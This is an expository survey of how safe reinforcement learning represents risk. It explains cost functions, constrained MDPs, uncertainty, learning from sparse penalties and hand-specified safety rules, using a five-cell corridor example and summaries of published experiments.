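# Representations of risk in safe reinforcement learning: hand-specified, distance-based and learned measures

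## What is a risk function, and how does a learning agent use one?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns a task by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and adjusts its behaviour to earn higher scores over time. Researchers have applied it to games, robots, data-centre cooling and medical treatment. In some of these fields an error can break a machine or injure a person, which makes plain trial and error hard to accept. Safe reinforcement learning is the subfield that deals with this problem. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) describes its goal as the best performance the agent can reach while satisfying safety constraints, both during training and after deployment.

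To avoid danger, an agent needs some way to represent it. A risk function maps a state, or a state and an action, to a number or a distribution that expresses how dangerous it is. The simplest kind is a rule written by a designer, such as "risk is 1 within a metre of the edge, otherwise 0". Other risk functions measure the distance to the nearest unsafe state, or estimate from experience how often accidents follow from the current state. Some return a whole distribution, such as the probabilities that the next accident is one, two or three steps away. Others measure how little experience the agent has of its current state.

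### A five-cell corridor

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process (MDP), a world in which what happens next depends only on the current situation and the agent's action. A corridor of five cells, numbered 0 to 4, is enough to show its parts. Cell 0 is full of water and cell 4 is the goal.

The *state* s is the agent's situation, here the number of the cell it is in. An *action* a is a choice the agent can make, here a step left or right. The transition probability P(s′ | s, a) is the chance that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. In the corridor, these probabilities depend on the floor. An agent that tries to move right slips with probability q and lands one cell to the left; otherwise it lands one cell to the right. The *reward* r(s, a) is the score for a step, here 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for everything else. An episode is one run from start to finish,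 and it ends in the water or at the goal.

A *policy* π gives the probability of each action in each state. Unless another policy is named, the agent in the corridor always tries to move right. The *return* of an episode is the sum of its rewards, where a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 shrinks later rewards more. The *value function* V(s) is the expected return from state s under a given policy, and ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy that maximizes this expected return.

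Value and danger are different quantities. On a floor where the agent slips half the time, cell 1 has a value of 0.25 (without discounting), because the agent reaches the goal from there in one episode in four. A corridor with no water and a guaranteed reward of 0.25 at the far end would have the same value.

### Cost, constraint and the probability of failure

Designers therefore often add a second signal. An *unsafe state* is a state the designer wants the agent never to enter, marked by a cost or by the end of the episode. A *cost* c(s, a) is a number, separate from the reward, that is positive when something unsafe happens. An MDP with a cost and a limit d on it is a *constrained MDP*, a framework that Kushwaha and colleagues trace to Eitan Altman's work of 1999:

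maximise over π: J(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]

subject to: J꜀(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ d

Here E stands for the expected value and the sums run over the time steps t. The agent should find the policy with the highest expected return among those whose expected total cost is at most d. A problem can have several costs, each with its own limit. Altman showed that a finite problem of this kind has an optimal policy that stays the same over time, provided that some policy can meet the limits. That policy may have to choose at random in some states, because mixing a bold and a cautious action can bring the expected cost exactly to the limit when neither action alone would.

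The *failure probability* of a state is the chance of reaching an unsafe state from there under a stated policy. In the corridor it follows from a few equations. The failure probability f is 1 in the water and 0 at the goal. In between, f(s) = q·f(s − 1) + (1 − q)·f(s + 1), since the next step leads left with probability q and right with probability 1 − q. Three floors give these solutions:

| Floor | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 |
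|---|---|---|---|
| Dry (q = 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Damp (q = 0.2) | 0.247 | 0.059 | 0.012 |
| Icy (q = 0.5) | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Cell 1 is next to the water on all three floors, but its failure probability ranges from 0 to 0.75. With each cell further from the water, the risk on the damp floor falls to a quarter or a fifth of its previous value, while on ice it falls by only 0.25. The risk depends on the policy as much as on the floor, as an agent that always steps left on the dry floor has a failure probability of 1 from every cell in the table.

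If entering an unsafe state has a cost of 1 and ends the episode, and every other step has a cost of 0, the expected total cost without discounting is the failure probability. Kushwaha and colleagues point out that with discounting the two are only "essentially" the same. With γ = 0.9, for example, the figure for cell 1 on ice drops from 0.75 to 0.67 because later falls count for less.

The expected number of accidents also differs from the probability of having one when the agent can survive an accident and continue. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) distinguishes a limit on the expected number of visits to unsafe states from a limit on the probability of ever visiting one. Suppose the agent in the icy corridor climbs out of the water into cell 1 after each fall and carries on. From cell 1, its probability of ever getting wet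 is still 0.75, but the expected number of falls is 3. The expected count can never be smaller than the probability, so a limit on the count also limits the probability, often much more strictly than the designer intended. Wachi and colleagues note that most researchers accept some such approximation or extra assumption because the probability constraint is very hard to solve directly.

### Five ways to use a risk function

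A risk function has an effect only if the agent uses it in learning or in choosing actions. There are five common places to use it.

- As a reward penalty: the designer subtracts a multiple λ of the risk from the reward. With λ = 2 and the failure probability as the risk, each step the agent spends in cell 1 of the icy corridor costs it 1.5 points.
- As a constraint: the agent maximises reward as before, but only among policies whose expected cost or risk stays under a limit, as in the constrained MDP.
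- As an action filter: a rule blocks or replaces any action whose estimated risk lies above a threshold. Kushwaha and colleagues describe a driving version that keeps the car at a minimum distance from other objects, whatever steering and acceleration the policy proposes.
- As a risk input: the designer appends the output of the risk function to the state that the policy sees. Villalobos-Arias, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Modeling Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, use the name "danger sense" for information of this sort, such as the distance to another car or to the nearest dangerous area.
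- As an auxiliary prediction target: the agent's neural network has to predict the risk as a side task, in the hope that the internal features it develops for the prediction also help with the main one. Kartal, Hernandez-Leal and Taylor's *Terminal Prediction as an Auxiliary Task for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025) cites, carries the idea in its title.

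A penalty needs a weight, and Kushwaha and colleagues warn that a designer has to tune it and still gets no guarantee that the agent respects any particular limit. Many algorithms for constrained MDPs therefore use a penalty but adjust its weight, λ, during training. After each round, the algorithm compares the cost J꜀ with the limit d and sets λ to λ + α(J꜀ − d), where α is a small step size. The weight rises while the cost is above the limit and falls, though never below zero, while the cost is under it.

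The requirements for the risk function also differ across the five uses. A penalty or constraint changes behaviour through learning, so the agent may have to make many mistakes before it improves. A filter can block dangerous actions from the first step, but only if the risk estimate is already good, and an estimate that is too high will lead it to block harmless actions too. Risk inputs and auxiliary targets don't rule out any actions, so an agent with a perfectly accurate risk estimate in its input can still walk into the water if neither its reward nor its cost discourages it.

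### Chance and ignorance

A risk of 0.25 can reflect chance in the environment (*aleatoric uncertainty*) or the agent's lack of knowledge (*epistemic uncertainty*). More data can remove only the epistemic kind. *JUCAL* (2026), which deals with classifiers, describes aleatoric uncertainty as what would remain for someone who knew the true probabilities exactly. For reinforcement learning, *Stochastic Actor-Critic* (2026) lists random rewards, random transitions and randomness in the policy as sources of aleatoric uncertainty. In the corridor, the slips are the only source.

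A veteran agent stands in cell 3 and has walked the corridor often enough to be sure that the floor is icy. Its chance of ending up in the water is 0.25. A newcomer stands in cell 2 of a corridor it has never entered, and considers a dry floor and an icy floor equally likely. Its chance of ending up in the water is 0 if the floor is dry and 0.5 if it is icy, which averages to 0.25.

The most common way to separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty uses Shannon entropy, which measures how uncertain an outcome is and equals 1 bit for a fair coin toss and 0 for a certainty. The total uncertainty is the entropy of the agent's prediction, 0.81 bits for both agents. The aleatoric part is the average entropy that would remain if the agent knew what floor it stands on, and the rest is epistemic. The veteran already knows the floor, so all 0.81 bits are aleatoric, and even five thousand more steps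 would not reduce them. The newcomer believes there is a 50% chance of ice. Learning that the floor is dry would leave it with 0 bits and learning that it is icy would leave 1 bit, so 0.5 bits are aleatoric and 0.31 bits are epistemic. Five steps without a slip would lower the newcomer's belief in ice from 50% to 3%.

This split can be wrong if the list of possibilities omits the true one. Suppose the newcomer's floor is damp, which it never considered. At the first slip it rules out "dry", concludes "icy", and puts the failure probability of cell 2 at 0.5 with zero epistemic uncertainty, when the true probability is 0.059. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) makes a related argument that, with finite data, the epistemic term in the standard formula only estimates how much uncertainty unlimited data would remove, and that this estimate can be far off. It also objects that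 researchers use "epistemic" for several different quantities, including variances, densities and entropies, so two papers that both report epistemic uncertainty may not be reporting the same thing.

Where the line falls also depends on the model. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a coin toss, which looks like pure chance until someone knows the coin's full physical state and can predict the result better than by guessing. Similarly, an agent whose camera detects wet patches might predict slips that seem random to an agent that sees only its cell number.

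Whether more data can remove uncertainty depends on where the data come from. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, constructs a case with two places, where all the training data come from the first and the results there are fair coin flips. A hidden bit decides the result in the second place and has no influence on the first. No amount of data from the first place lowers the uncertainty about the second, which stays at one bit, but a single observation in the second place removes all of it. This is a particular problem for safe reinforcement learning, because unsafe states are where nobody wants the agent to collect samples. If some cells can be more slippery than others, an agent that always turns round at cell 2 will never find out how slippery cell 1 is.

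A risk-averse agent can still behave badly if it ignores how uncertain its risk estimates are. In a driving simulation in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026), a short route crosses three hazard cells and ends in a crash in about 27% of drives, while a longer detour is safe. Two agents followed the same risk-averse rule. One used only its single best estimate of the crash probability, and it drove into the hazard cells as long as it had few observations of them. The other used a set of crash probabilities consistent with its data, and it kept to safe routes throughout. The test is small and artificial, but the agents differed only in how they treated uncertainty, so that difference explains their behavior.

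### How researchers have sorted risks

Most later surveys start from the one García and Fernández published in 2015. According to Wachi and colleagues, it sorted the criteria that a safe agent can optimise into four groups: constrained criteria, worst-case criteria, risk-sensitive criteria (which build a measure of risk into the objective) and all others. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues tried to classify the risks themselves rather than the methods.

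The basic unit is the transition, a triple of state, action and next state. A transition's utility is its reward plus the value of the next state.

A *domain risk* is a set of transitions each of which could, by chance, have turned out better with the same action from the same state. A slip from cell 1 into the water on the damp floor is a domain risk, because the same attempt to move right could have ended in cell 2. A *policy risk* exists when a policy allows a transition although a different action from that state could have led to a better one. A policy that steps left from cell 1 on a dry floor creates a policy risk that does not depend on chance. An *exploration risk* is a set of transitions that are both undesirable, meaning that the reward is below some threshold, and unfamiliar, meaning that the agent's confidence in its own model of that state and action is below another threshold.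 For a new agent on a dry floor, the water is an exploration risk if the designer gives it a negative reward, since undesirability is defined by reward alone.

Exploration risk is the only one of the three that changes as the agent learns. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues give the example of a hole in a deterministic world, which is an exploration risk at first but never a domain risk, because an agent with enough experience can avoid it completely. Similarly, experience makes the dry corridor safe, but the damp corridor keeps a failure probability of 0.247 in cell 1 however well the agent knows it.

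They applied these definitions to 72 papers, which they had selected from 418 published between January 2017 and August 2022. They found 178 "risk factors", meaning domain or exploration risks that an experiment contained. They didn't count policy risks, since any non-trivial problem has them. Ninety of the risk factors involved only epistemic uncertainty, and the other 88 also involved aleatoric uncertainty. They treat every risk as epistemic at first because they assume that every agent starts out ignorant. The figures therefore describe the test environments and don't show whether the agents could tell the two kinds of uncertainty apart.

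Most of the dangers were simple. Hazard states, which hurt the agent but let it continue, appeared 36 times, and death states, which end its task, appeared 32 times. Random transitions such as slips appeared 22 times, constraints 20 times and costs 16 times. Danger sense, the closest thing in the mapping to a risk input, appeared 6 times.

The figures on frequency are more troubling, because many of the accidents that engineers worry about most are rare, and these experiments provide little evidence about rare accidents. In 112 cases the bad outcome was certain once the agent took the relevant action. Only 4 risk factors had a probability between 1% and 10%, and none were found below 1%, though the frequency of 35 could not be determined.

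Constrained criteria were the most common method, used in 18 studies. Risk-sensitive methods usually used a weighted sum of return and risk. None of the 72 papers optimised for the worst case. The most common experiments were robot control and grid worlds (small maps of cells, like the corridor). 58 papers covered only one field of application.

The mapping stops in 2022, and later surveys sort the field differently. Wachi and colleagues list seven forms of constraint. Kushwaha and colleagues start with a limit on expected total cost and add limits that must hold at every step, limits on the probability of failure, limits on risk measures such as conditional value-at-risk (the average over the worst few per cent of outcomes), trade-offs between several objectives, and rules in formal logic. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) organizes its safety chapter largely by technique,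 from constrained MDPs and safety critics (networks that estimate how likely an action is to end in failure) to shields and action masks. These schemes help a designer who already trusts the risk estimate decide how to use it, but they help less with the estimate itself. In Kushwaha and colleagues' list, for example, a limit on the probability of failure is the same type of constraint for the veteran on the ice as for the newcomer who has never been on the floor.

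## Why does an agent not learn danger well from penalties alone?

If a designer subtracts points for every accident instead of using a risk function, the agent has to have accidents before it can learn which states are dangerous. It may then become too cautious to finish its task, or forget the danger once it has learned to avoid it. The method still works in principle, because the value of a state includes the penalties that follow it. With enough experience, cell 1 of the icy corridor ends up with a lower value than cell 3.

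### No cost until the accident

Safe reinforcement learning typically uses an *indicator cost*, which is 1 when something unsafe happens and 0 otherwise. In one driving task from *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* (2026), the cost is 1 if the car comes within a distance of 0.2 of another vehicle, but at 0.21 it is 0, the same as on an empty road. Each recorded drive stops at the first violation and has a single label, which shows that something went wrong but not which earlier decisions contributed.

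Suppose an agent in the damp corridor uses temporal-difference learning to estimate the future penalty from each cell. After each step, it moves the estimate for the cell it left a tenth of the way towards the sum of the step's penalty and the estimate for the cell it reached. All estimates stay at 0 until the first fall, when the penalty of 1 raises the estimate for cell 1 to 0.1. The estimate for cell 2 rises to 0.01 only when the agent next slips from there into cell 1, and the estimate for cell 3 reaches about 0.001 only after a later slip from cell 3 into cell 2. All three estimates are still far below the true failure probabilities.

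If the agent starts each episode in cell 3, it falls in once every 85 episodes on average, and there is a 55% chance that it doesn't fall in during its first 50 episodes. If it estimates this risk by counting falls, it needs about 16 of them, spread over more than 1,300 episodes, to bring the standard error down to a quarter of the true value.

Learning from penalties is even harder in larger worlds. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties* (Marchesini, Marzari and colleagues, 2023) points out that an indicator cost gives no information about the area around an accident. If a robot drives forward and hits a wall, the same action would also have caused a collision from many neighbouring positions, but the robot has to hit the wall from several of them before its cost estimate covers the area. Marchesini and colleagues replaced the indicator with a penalty that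 measures how often the policy would choose the bad action in nearby states. In their navigation tasks, this produced fewer collisions than methods that used the indicator cost. The result supports their argument, but information about nearby states may not explain all of the improvement, because their penalty also uses a designer's knowledge of the task, such as the robot's size and speed.

A more frequent cost can create new problems. *AutoCost* (2023) tests a cost equal to how much closer the agent moved to the nearest hazard in the last step. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), an algorithm that tries to keep every policy update within the cost limit, quickly reached zero violations with this cost but earned less reward. In the corridor, this cost would be the same for a slip from cell 3 to cell 2 as for a slip from cell 1 into the water. Other hand-designed costs in the paper also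 failed to achieve both zero violations and a satisfactory reward.

### Early accidents can end exploration

An agent in cell 2 of the damp corridor can try for the goal or stand still. Reaching the goal earns 1 point, entering the water loses 10, and standing still earns 0. Trying for the goal earns 0.35 points on average, so it is the better choice, but the agent has to estimate that average from its own attempts. It tries once, then continues only while the running average of its results is at least 0.

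A fall on any of the first ten attempts pushes the average below 0, and the agent then stands still permanently. This happens to 45% of agents. They overestimate the danger and never correct the mistake, because standing still gives them no new data about the floor.

A smaller penalty would make this trap less likely, but it would also make real danger more acceptable to the agent. With a penalty above 16 points, standing still really is the better choice in this corridor. *ROSARL* (2023) describes this as a general dilemma for designers, because penalties that are too small lead to unsafe behaviour and ones that are too large may slow learning.

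Neural networks can make the trap worse. A table stores a separate value for every cell, but a network computes all values with the same weights, so a fall that lowers the value of the cell beside the water can also lower the values of cells that look similar. If the agent has rarely reached the goal, it has few good experiences to raise those values again.

Networks can also give early experience too much influence, even when there are no accidents. *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nikishin, Schwarzer et al., 2022) defines primacy bias as a tendency to overfit initial experiences that damages the rest of learning. Many algorithms keep past steps in a *replay buffer* and train on them repeatedly, so the network has trained most often on the earliest steps, which have been in the buffer longest.

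Researchers used Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a common algorithm for continuous control, to teach a simulated four-legged robot to run. In an extreme test, one agent collected 100 steps and made 100,000 updates on them before returning to normal training. It still hadn't recovered after almost a million further steps. Another agent, trained with a more realistic nine updates per step, also performed poorly. A newly initialised agent learned quickly when it started with the second agent's stored experience, so the data were good enough and the problem was the old network's inability to learn well from them.

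These experiments did not involve safety penalties, but Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to them in *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*. They argue that severe penalties early in training make an agent overestimate risk and stop exploring, so that it learns from only a narrow region of the state space. Their argument combines two problems. The four-legged robot had useful data but couldn't learn from them, while the agent that stands still in cell 2 can still learn but has stopped collecting useful data. A new network would help the robot, but it would help the corridor agent only by making it try again, at the risk of more falls.

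The explanation for the first fault has also changed since 2022. According to the survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), researchers now attribute it less to early overfitting and more to causes they can measure, such as dead neurons, growing weights and a collapse in the variety of features the network represents.

### The agent forgets what it avoids

An agent that has learned to avoid the water may not stay safe. Once it stops falling in, no new falls enter its replay buffer. If the buffer holds the latest 10,000 steps, the record of the last fall is gone 10,000 steps later. Training continues on the other cells, and because the network uses the same weights for every cell, the value of cell 1 can drift upwards until the agent goes there again.

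*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018) describes this as catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses what it learned earlier as it trains on new data. A larger penalty doesn't solve the problem, because the penalty is deleted from the buffer along with the accident. A buffer that keeps everything retains the accidents, but they become a small share of the data. With 50 falls among a million stored steps and 32 steps per update, the network trains on a fall once in every 625 updates on average.

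In Adventure Seeker, a small game built to provoke this effect, a player stands on a hill at a position between 0 and 1 and moves left or right by 0.01 per turn, plus some random noise. The reward each turn equals the position, so it is highest just before the right-hand edge, where the player falls off and the episode ends. The solution is simply to go right below some threshold position and left above it. A *deep Q-network* (DQN) estimates the return of each action (its *Q-value*) and normally takes the action with the highest estimate. A DQN trained on this game quickly learned to avoid the edge, but with continued training it collapsed into a policy that always went right.

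A game built to trigger a failure can't show how common the failure is, so the results on Cart-Pole, a standard exercise in which the agent balances a pole on a cart, are more worrying. A perfect policy never drops the pole, but the DQN kept having catastrophes at a constant rate. Training more often on the stored catastrophes didn't help. Adding a separate network to predict imminent catastrophes, with a permanent store of the states leading up to them, did help.

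A larger buffer helps the agent remember its accidents but also keeps the earliest ones in use for longer, so reducing forgetting can worsen primacy bias. A smaller buffer may not prevent this bias, though, since Nikishin and colleagues found signs of it both in algorithms that stored all their experience and in one that kept only the latest 100,000 steps.

### The island experiment

Mani and colleagues tested whether an agent learns better when it doesn't have to infer danger from penalties. They used Island Navigation, a small grid world from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), a collection designed to expose safety problems in learning agents. The agent has to cross an island to a goal without stepping into the surrounding water. It can move left, right, up or down, but it cannot stay in place. Entering the water brings a penalty and ends the episode.

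An agent trained on a single fixed map could memorise a sequence of moves, so Mani and colleagues made four versions with different starts, goals and water cells, and chose one at random for each episode. The agents saw an image of the whole grid and earned a reward only at the goal. One DQN agent received no other information. Another also received the Manhattan distance to the nearest water cell, the number of horizontal and vertical steps needed to get there.

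| | Image only | Image and distance to water |
|---|---|---|
| Q-values | Low in all states | Low at distance 1, high at distance 3 |
| Exploration | Wide at first, then confined to a few cells | Covers a larger part of the island |
| Final behaviour | Moves back and forth near the start and rarely reaches the goal | Follows an optimal policy |

Both agents explored at first. The one without distances soon began moving back and forth between two or three cells near the start until the episode hit its limit of 100 steps. It was safe but had a low average return. Its Q-values were low everywhere, so they gave little indication that some parts of the island were much safer than others.

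The image already showed every water cell, so the distance added no information about the map. The first agent could have worked out the distance from the image, but its rewards and penalties didn't lead its network to do so. This means the agent's difficulty was in learning from what it saw.

Mani and colleagues also trained two variants of DQN that represent uncertainty. C51 predicts a probability distribution over returns instead of a single average, which captures aleatoric uncertainty. Bootstrapped DQN trains several value estimates on different samples of experience, and disagreement between them indicates epistemic uncertainty. If either variant had overcome the excessive caution without seeing the distances, there would be less need for a separate measure of danger, but their discussion covers only the plain DQN agents. The island is also a poor test for C51 because its moves have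 fixed results, so once the map is visible, the only remaining randomness comes from the agent's own exploration.

### Resets and strict cost limits

To counter the damage that early experience can do to a network, Nikishin and colleagues periodically reset some or all of its layers while keeping the replay buffer. On a set of simulated control tasks, this raised SAC's average score, taken over the middle half of runs by score, from 501 to 656. Performance dropped briefly after each reset, which they acknowledged could be undesirable where mistakes during training are harmful.

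In an appendix, Mani and colleagues report that a DQN agent with resets had significantly more failures during training than one without, and didn't perform significantly better. One possible reason is that a timid agent's buffer contains little that a new network could use. In *Sample-Efficient and Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning via Reset Deep Ensemble Agents* (2023), Kim, Shin and colleagues had earlier added resets to a safe learning algorithm on three tasks in Safety Gym, a set of simulations where robots reach goals or press buttons among hazards. The return improved slightly, but the safety cost during training rose sharply. They explain that a reset erases what the agent knows about which states to avoid, so it may keep visiting them until it relearns their cost.

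Training two agents together and resetting them in turn reduced the damage from resets. The method chose between the agents' proposed actions using estimates from the agent that had gone longer without a reset, so it rarely followed the newly reset one. This gave a higher return than simple resets and a much lower safety cost during training. Resets may therefore still be useful in safe reinforcement learning, but only if something else retains what was learned about danger in the meantime.

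Mani and colleagues also tested CPO with stricter cost limits on AdroitHandPen, a task in which a simulated robot hand with 24 degrees of freedom has to turn a pen to a target orientation. Dropping the pen has a cost of 1 and can happen at most once per episode, so a limit of 0.01 allows roughly one drop in a hundred episodes. As they lowered the limit, the hand dropped the pen less often but also became worse at the task. At 0.01, it didn't move and learned nothing about turning the pen.

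Mani and colleagues see this as another case of early penalties causing lasting caution. That may be right, but the test doesn't rule out a simpler explanation. A motionless hand meets the limit, while an unskilled hand that moves will often drop the pen, so CPO could favour stillness even if early accidents left no lasting bias. Training a hand under a loose limit and tightening it later would help separate the two explanations. Mani and colleagues used a limit of 0.1 in their main experiments on this task.

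### What a toy grid can and cannot show

Leike and colleagues suggest treating their grids as "minimal safety checks" because an algorithm that behaves unsafely in such a simple world is unlikely to behave safely in a complicated one. A failure on the grid is therefore more informative than a success. The image-only agent shows that penalties can leave a standard algorithm stuck even when it can see the entire world. The other agent's success is weaker evidence, since a method that works on a small island may still fail in a more complicated setting, such as a road.

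The reward may also have contributed to the caution. In the original grids, an agent loses 1 point for each step, even if it only moves back and forth. Mani and colleagues describe a reward only at the goal and a penalty only in the water. Without a penalty for each step, an agent loses nothing by waiting near the start, much like standing still in the corridor.

It's also unclear how much of the improvement came from information about danger itself. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (2025) notes that on the original 8-by-6 island, moving away from the goal coincides with reaching the water. The distance to water can therefore also help show the way to the goal. The four new maps probably weaken this link, but a third agent given another useful number, such as the distance to the goal, would have been a better check. A network could also memorise four maps, though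 less easily than one, so the experiment can't show how well the agent would cope with an unfamiliar island.

The biggest limitation is that the agent had the exact distance from the first step. Most agents outside a simulation don't, and if they have to learn it from their own accidents, they face the same shortage of data as an agent that learns from penalties. Nothing slips on the island either, so the experiment can't show whether the distance would help as much on ice.

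## What can a designer specify in advance?

A designer who knows which situations are dangerous can specify them before training, so the agent doesn't have to discover them through accidents. The simplest specification is an indicator cost, which marks only the accident. A designer can also use a cost that rises as the agent approaches an accident, or write rules that forbid certain actions in certain states. These methods depend on what the designer knows, and a misplaced penalty can make the agent avoid a safe route.

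### Grading the cost

In the corridor, a graded cost might be 1 in cell 0, 0.5 in cell 1 and 0.25 in cell 2. The agent then receives a cost of 0.5 as a warning the first time it enters cell 1, even if it never falls in.

The numbers are hard to choose. On ice, the failure probability is 0.75 in cell 1 and 0.5 in cell 2, so 0.5 and 0.25 are too low as estimates. On the damp floor they are too high, and on the dry floor both should be 0. The total cost is also harder to interpret. With an indicator cost that ends the episode, a limit of 0.1 allows one fall in ten episodes. With the graded cost, an agent that spends ten steps in cell 1 and never gets wet accumulates a cost of 5, the same as five falls.

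A designer can also vary the penalty within a forbidden region. *Verification and Interpretation-Driven Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework* (Yang, Zheng and Chen, 2024) uses a penalty that is 0 at the edge of a forbidden range and normally rises to its maximum near the middle. If speeds between 2 and 4 are forbidden and both edges count equally, a speed of 2.5 gets half the penalty of a speed of 3. The penalty therefore distinguishes minor violations from serious ones and indicates which direction leads out of the range.

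### Rules about states and actions

Many dangers depend on what the agent does as well as where it is. An agent near a wall is in danger if it drives towards the wall, but not if it turns away. The violation metric of Marchesini and colleagues penalises this kind of danger. It starts from a *property*, which is a region of states and an action that the policy should not choose there.

They tested it on a Turtlebot3, a small wheeled robot that observes 11 laser distance readings and its goal's distance and direction. One property is "if there is an obstacle close in front, do not go forward". Its region contains every state in which the front laser reads between 0 and 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, whatever the other lasers read and wherever the goal is. They chose 0.05 because their measurements showed it was the shortest distance at which the robot could still turn away at full speed. Two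 similar properties cover obstacles on the left and right.

The penalty works as follows:

1. The algorithm checks which properties have a region that contains the current state. If there are none, the penalty is 0.
2. It draws a fixed number of random states from each matching region.
3. It feeds these states to the policy network and counts how often the network would choose the forbidden action.
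4. It divides the count by the number of states drawn and subtracts the result from the reward.
5. If the robot enters an unsafe state, the algorithm adds a new property, made of a fixed-size region around that state and the action that led to it.

Ten networks saved at random points in training would have driven forward in 81% of the sampled states with an obstacle in front, giving a penalty of 0.81. Formal verification can calculate the violation rate exactly by using mathematical proof to cover every state in the region, but it took more than two and a half minutes per evaluation. Sampling 100 states took about 0.05 seconds and gave an average violation rate of 76.0% across the three properties, compared with the exact figure of 76.5%.

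Unlike a graded cost, this penalty doesn't discourage the agent from going near an obstacle. A robot right in front of a wall receives no penalty if its network would turn away from every such wall. The metric also measures only the agent's decisions, not the chance that an action goes wrong. In the corridor, under the property "in cell 1, do not step left", an agent that always tries to step right has a violation of 0 on all three floors, yet on ice it falls in three times out of four from cell 1.

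### How well the violation penalty works

Marchesini and colleagues trained robots in simulated arenas of 4 by 4 metres, with fixed or moving obstacles. In two of the arenas, the robot incurred a penalty for hitting an obstacle but could drive straight through it, which gave it an incentive to take unsafe shortcuts. They then tested the best policies in a larger arena not used in training. All the agents used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that keeps each change to the policy small.

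| Agent | Goals reached | Collision cost | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO without a safety signal | 10.0 | 52.0 | 63.7 |
| PPO with an indicator penalty | 6.4 | 25.5 | 29.2 |
| PPO with the violation penalty | 7.7 | 17.9 | 18.8 |
| PPO with a cost limit | 2.5 | 18.2 | 19.5 |

The agent trained with the violation penalty reached more goals and collided less often than the one trained with the indicator penalty. The agent with a cost limit collided about as rarely as the violation-penalty agent but reached only a third as many goals. The violation penalty's advantage over the indicator penalty was smaller during training. By the end of training, it had reduced unsafe decisions by about 2.2% (1,320 decisions) and 4.6% (2,760 decisions) compared with the indicator penalty in the two arenas with pass-through obstacles.

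The violation penalty looks less effective when the finished networks are formally verified. In the arena with fixed obstacles, agents trained with the penalty would still drive forward in 23% of the states with an obstacle in front, and turn left in 46% of the states with an obstacle on the left. For plain PPO, which has no safety signal, the figures were 25% and 49%. With moving obstacles, the penalty cut wrong left turns from 36% to 5% but hardly changed the figure for driving forward. These percentages count every state in the region equally, including many that a robot may never meet, so a network can violate a property in many states and still collide fairly rarely.

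Marchesini and colleagues describe a further experiment as a test on SafeMuJoCo, a standard family of simulated control tasks, but the task they report is Safe-DroneRun, which uses a simulated drone. Good properties for a drone are hard to write by hand, so every property came from a failure during training. Over ten runs, the violation penalty gave the best balance of reward and cost, while the agent with a cost limit of 20 struggled to stay below it. They show these results as learning curves and give no final scores.

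The paper acknowledges several limits. Writing properties by hand requires knowing how the agent moves, and a property generated from a failure forbids only one action even if several are unsafe. Camera images would need further research, because a region of images is much harder to describe than a range of laser readings. The penalty also doesn't guarantee that the finished policy is safe.

Yang and colleagues aim to guarantee that a trained network satisfies a given rule by making verification part of training. Their method, Reintrainer, alternates between training the network and finding the strictest version of the rule that the network already satisfies. Suppose the rule requires an output above 0, but the verifier can so far prove only that the output stays above −5. The gap of 5 can then set the strength of the penalty in the next round, and training continues until the verifier proves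 the full rule. On six small control tasks, the final networks provably satisfied all their rules and earned at least as much reward as ordinarily trained networks, which satisfied the rules in only three of the tasks.

Proving that a network obeys a rule does not prove that the agent is safe. A verifier could show that an agent never chooses to step left in cell 1, but on ice the agent would fall in as often as before. Yang and colleagues note that, for rules that span several steps, their verifier cannot by itself handle random or unknown environments.

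### When a penalty changes the best route

Suppose an agent can take two routes to a goal. The short one takes 4 steps and passes through 3 cells beside water, while the long one takes 8 steps and stays away from the water. The agent loses 1 point per step and gains 10 at the goal, with no discounting. It never slips, so it can't fall in on either route. It scores 10 − 4 = 6 points on the short route and 10 − 8 = 2 on the long one.

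A cautious designer now subtracts p points for every waterside cell the agent enters. The short route earns 6 − 3p, so the long route is better when p is above 4/3. The agent then walks twice as far, even though the waterside cells aren't dangerous.

Some added rewards can never have this effect. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied *reward shaping*, in which a designer adds extra rewards to guide learning. They proved that the best policy stays the same if the extra reward for moving from state s to state s′ has the form

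F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where Φ, the *potential*, can be any function of the state. The agent gains points for moving to a state with a higher potential and gives them back when it leaves. Over a whole episode of T steps, all the terms in between cancel:

Σ γᵗ F(sₜ, sₜ₊₁) = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If Φ is 0 in every state where the episode can end, only the starting state matters, and the policy does not affect it.

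A designer could give the three waterside cells a potential of −2 and every other cell a potential of 0. The agent then loses 2 extra points when it steps into the first waterside cell, loses nothing extra when it moves between waterside cells, and regains the 2 points when it steps from the last one to the goal.

| Added term | Short route | Long route |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 2 |
| Penalty of 1 per waterside cell | 3 | 2 |
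| Penalty of 2 per waterside cell | 0 | 2 |
| Potential of −2 in waterside cells | 6 | 2 |

Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of change, apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number, can make a worse policy look best unless the designer knows more about the environment. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) characterises the full set of changes that preserve optimal policies.

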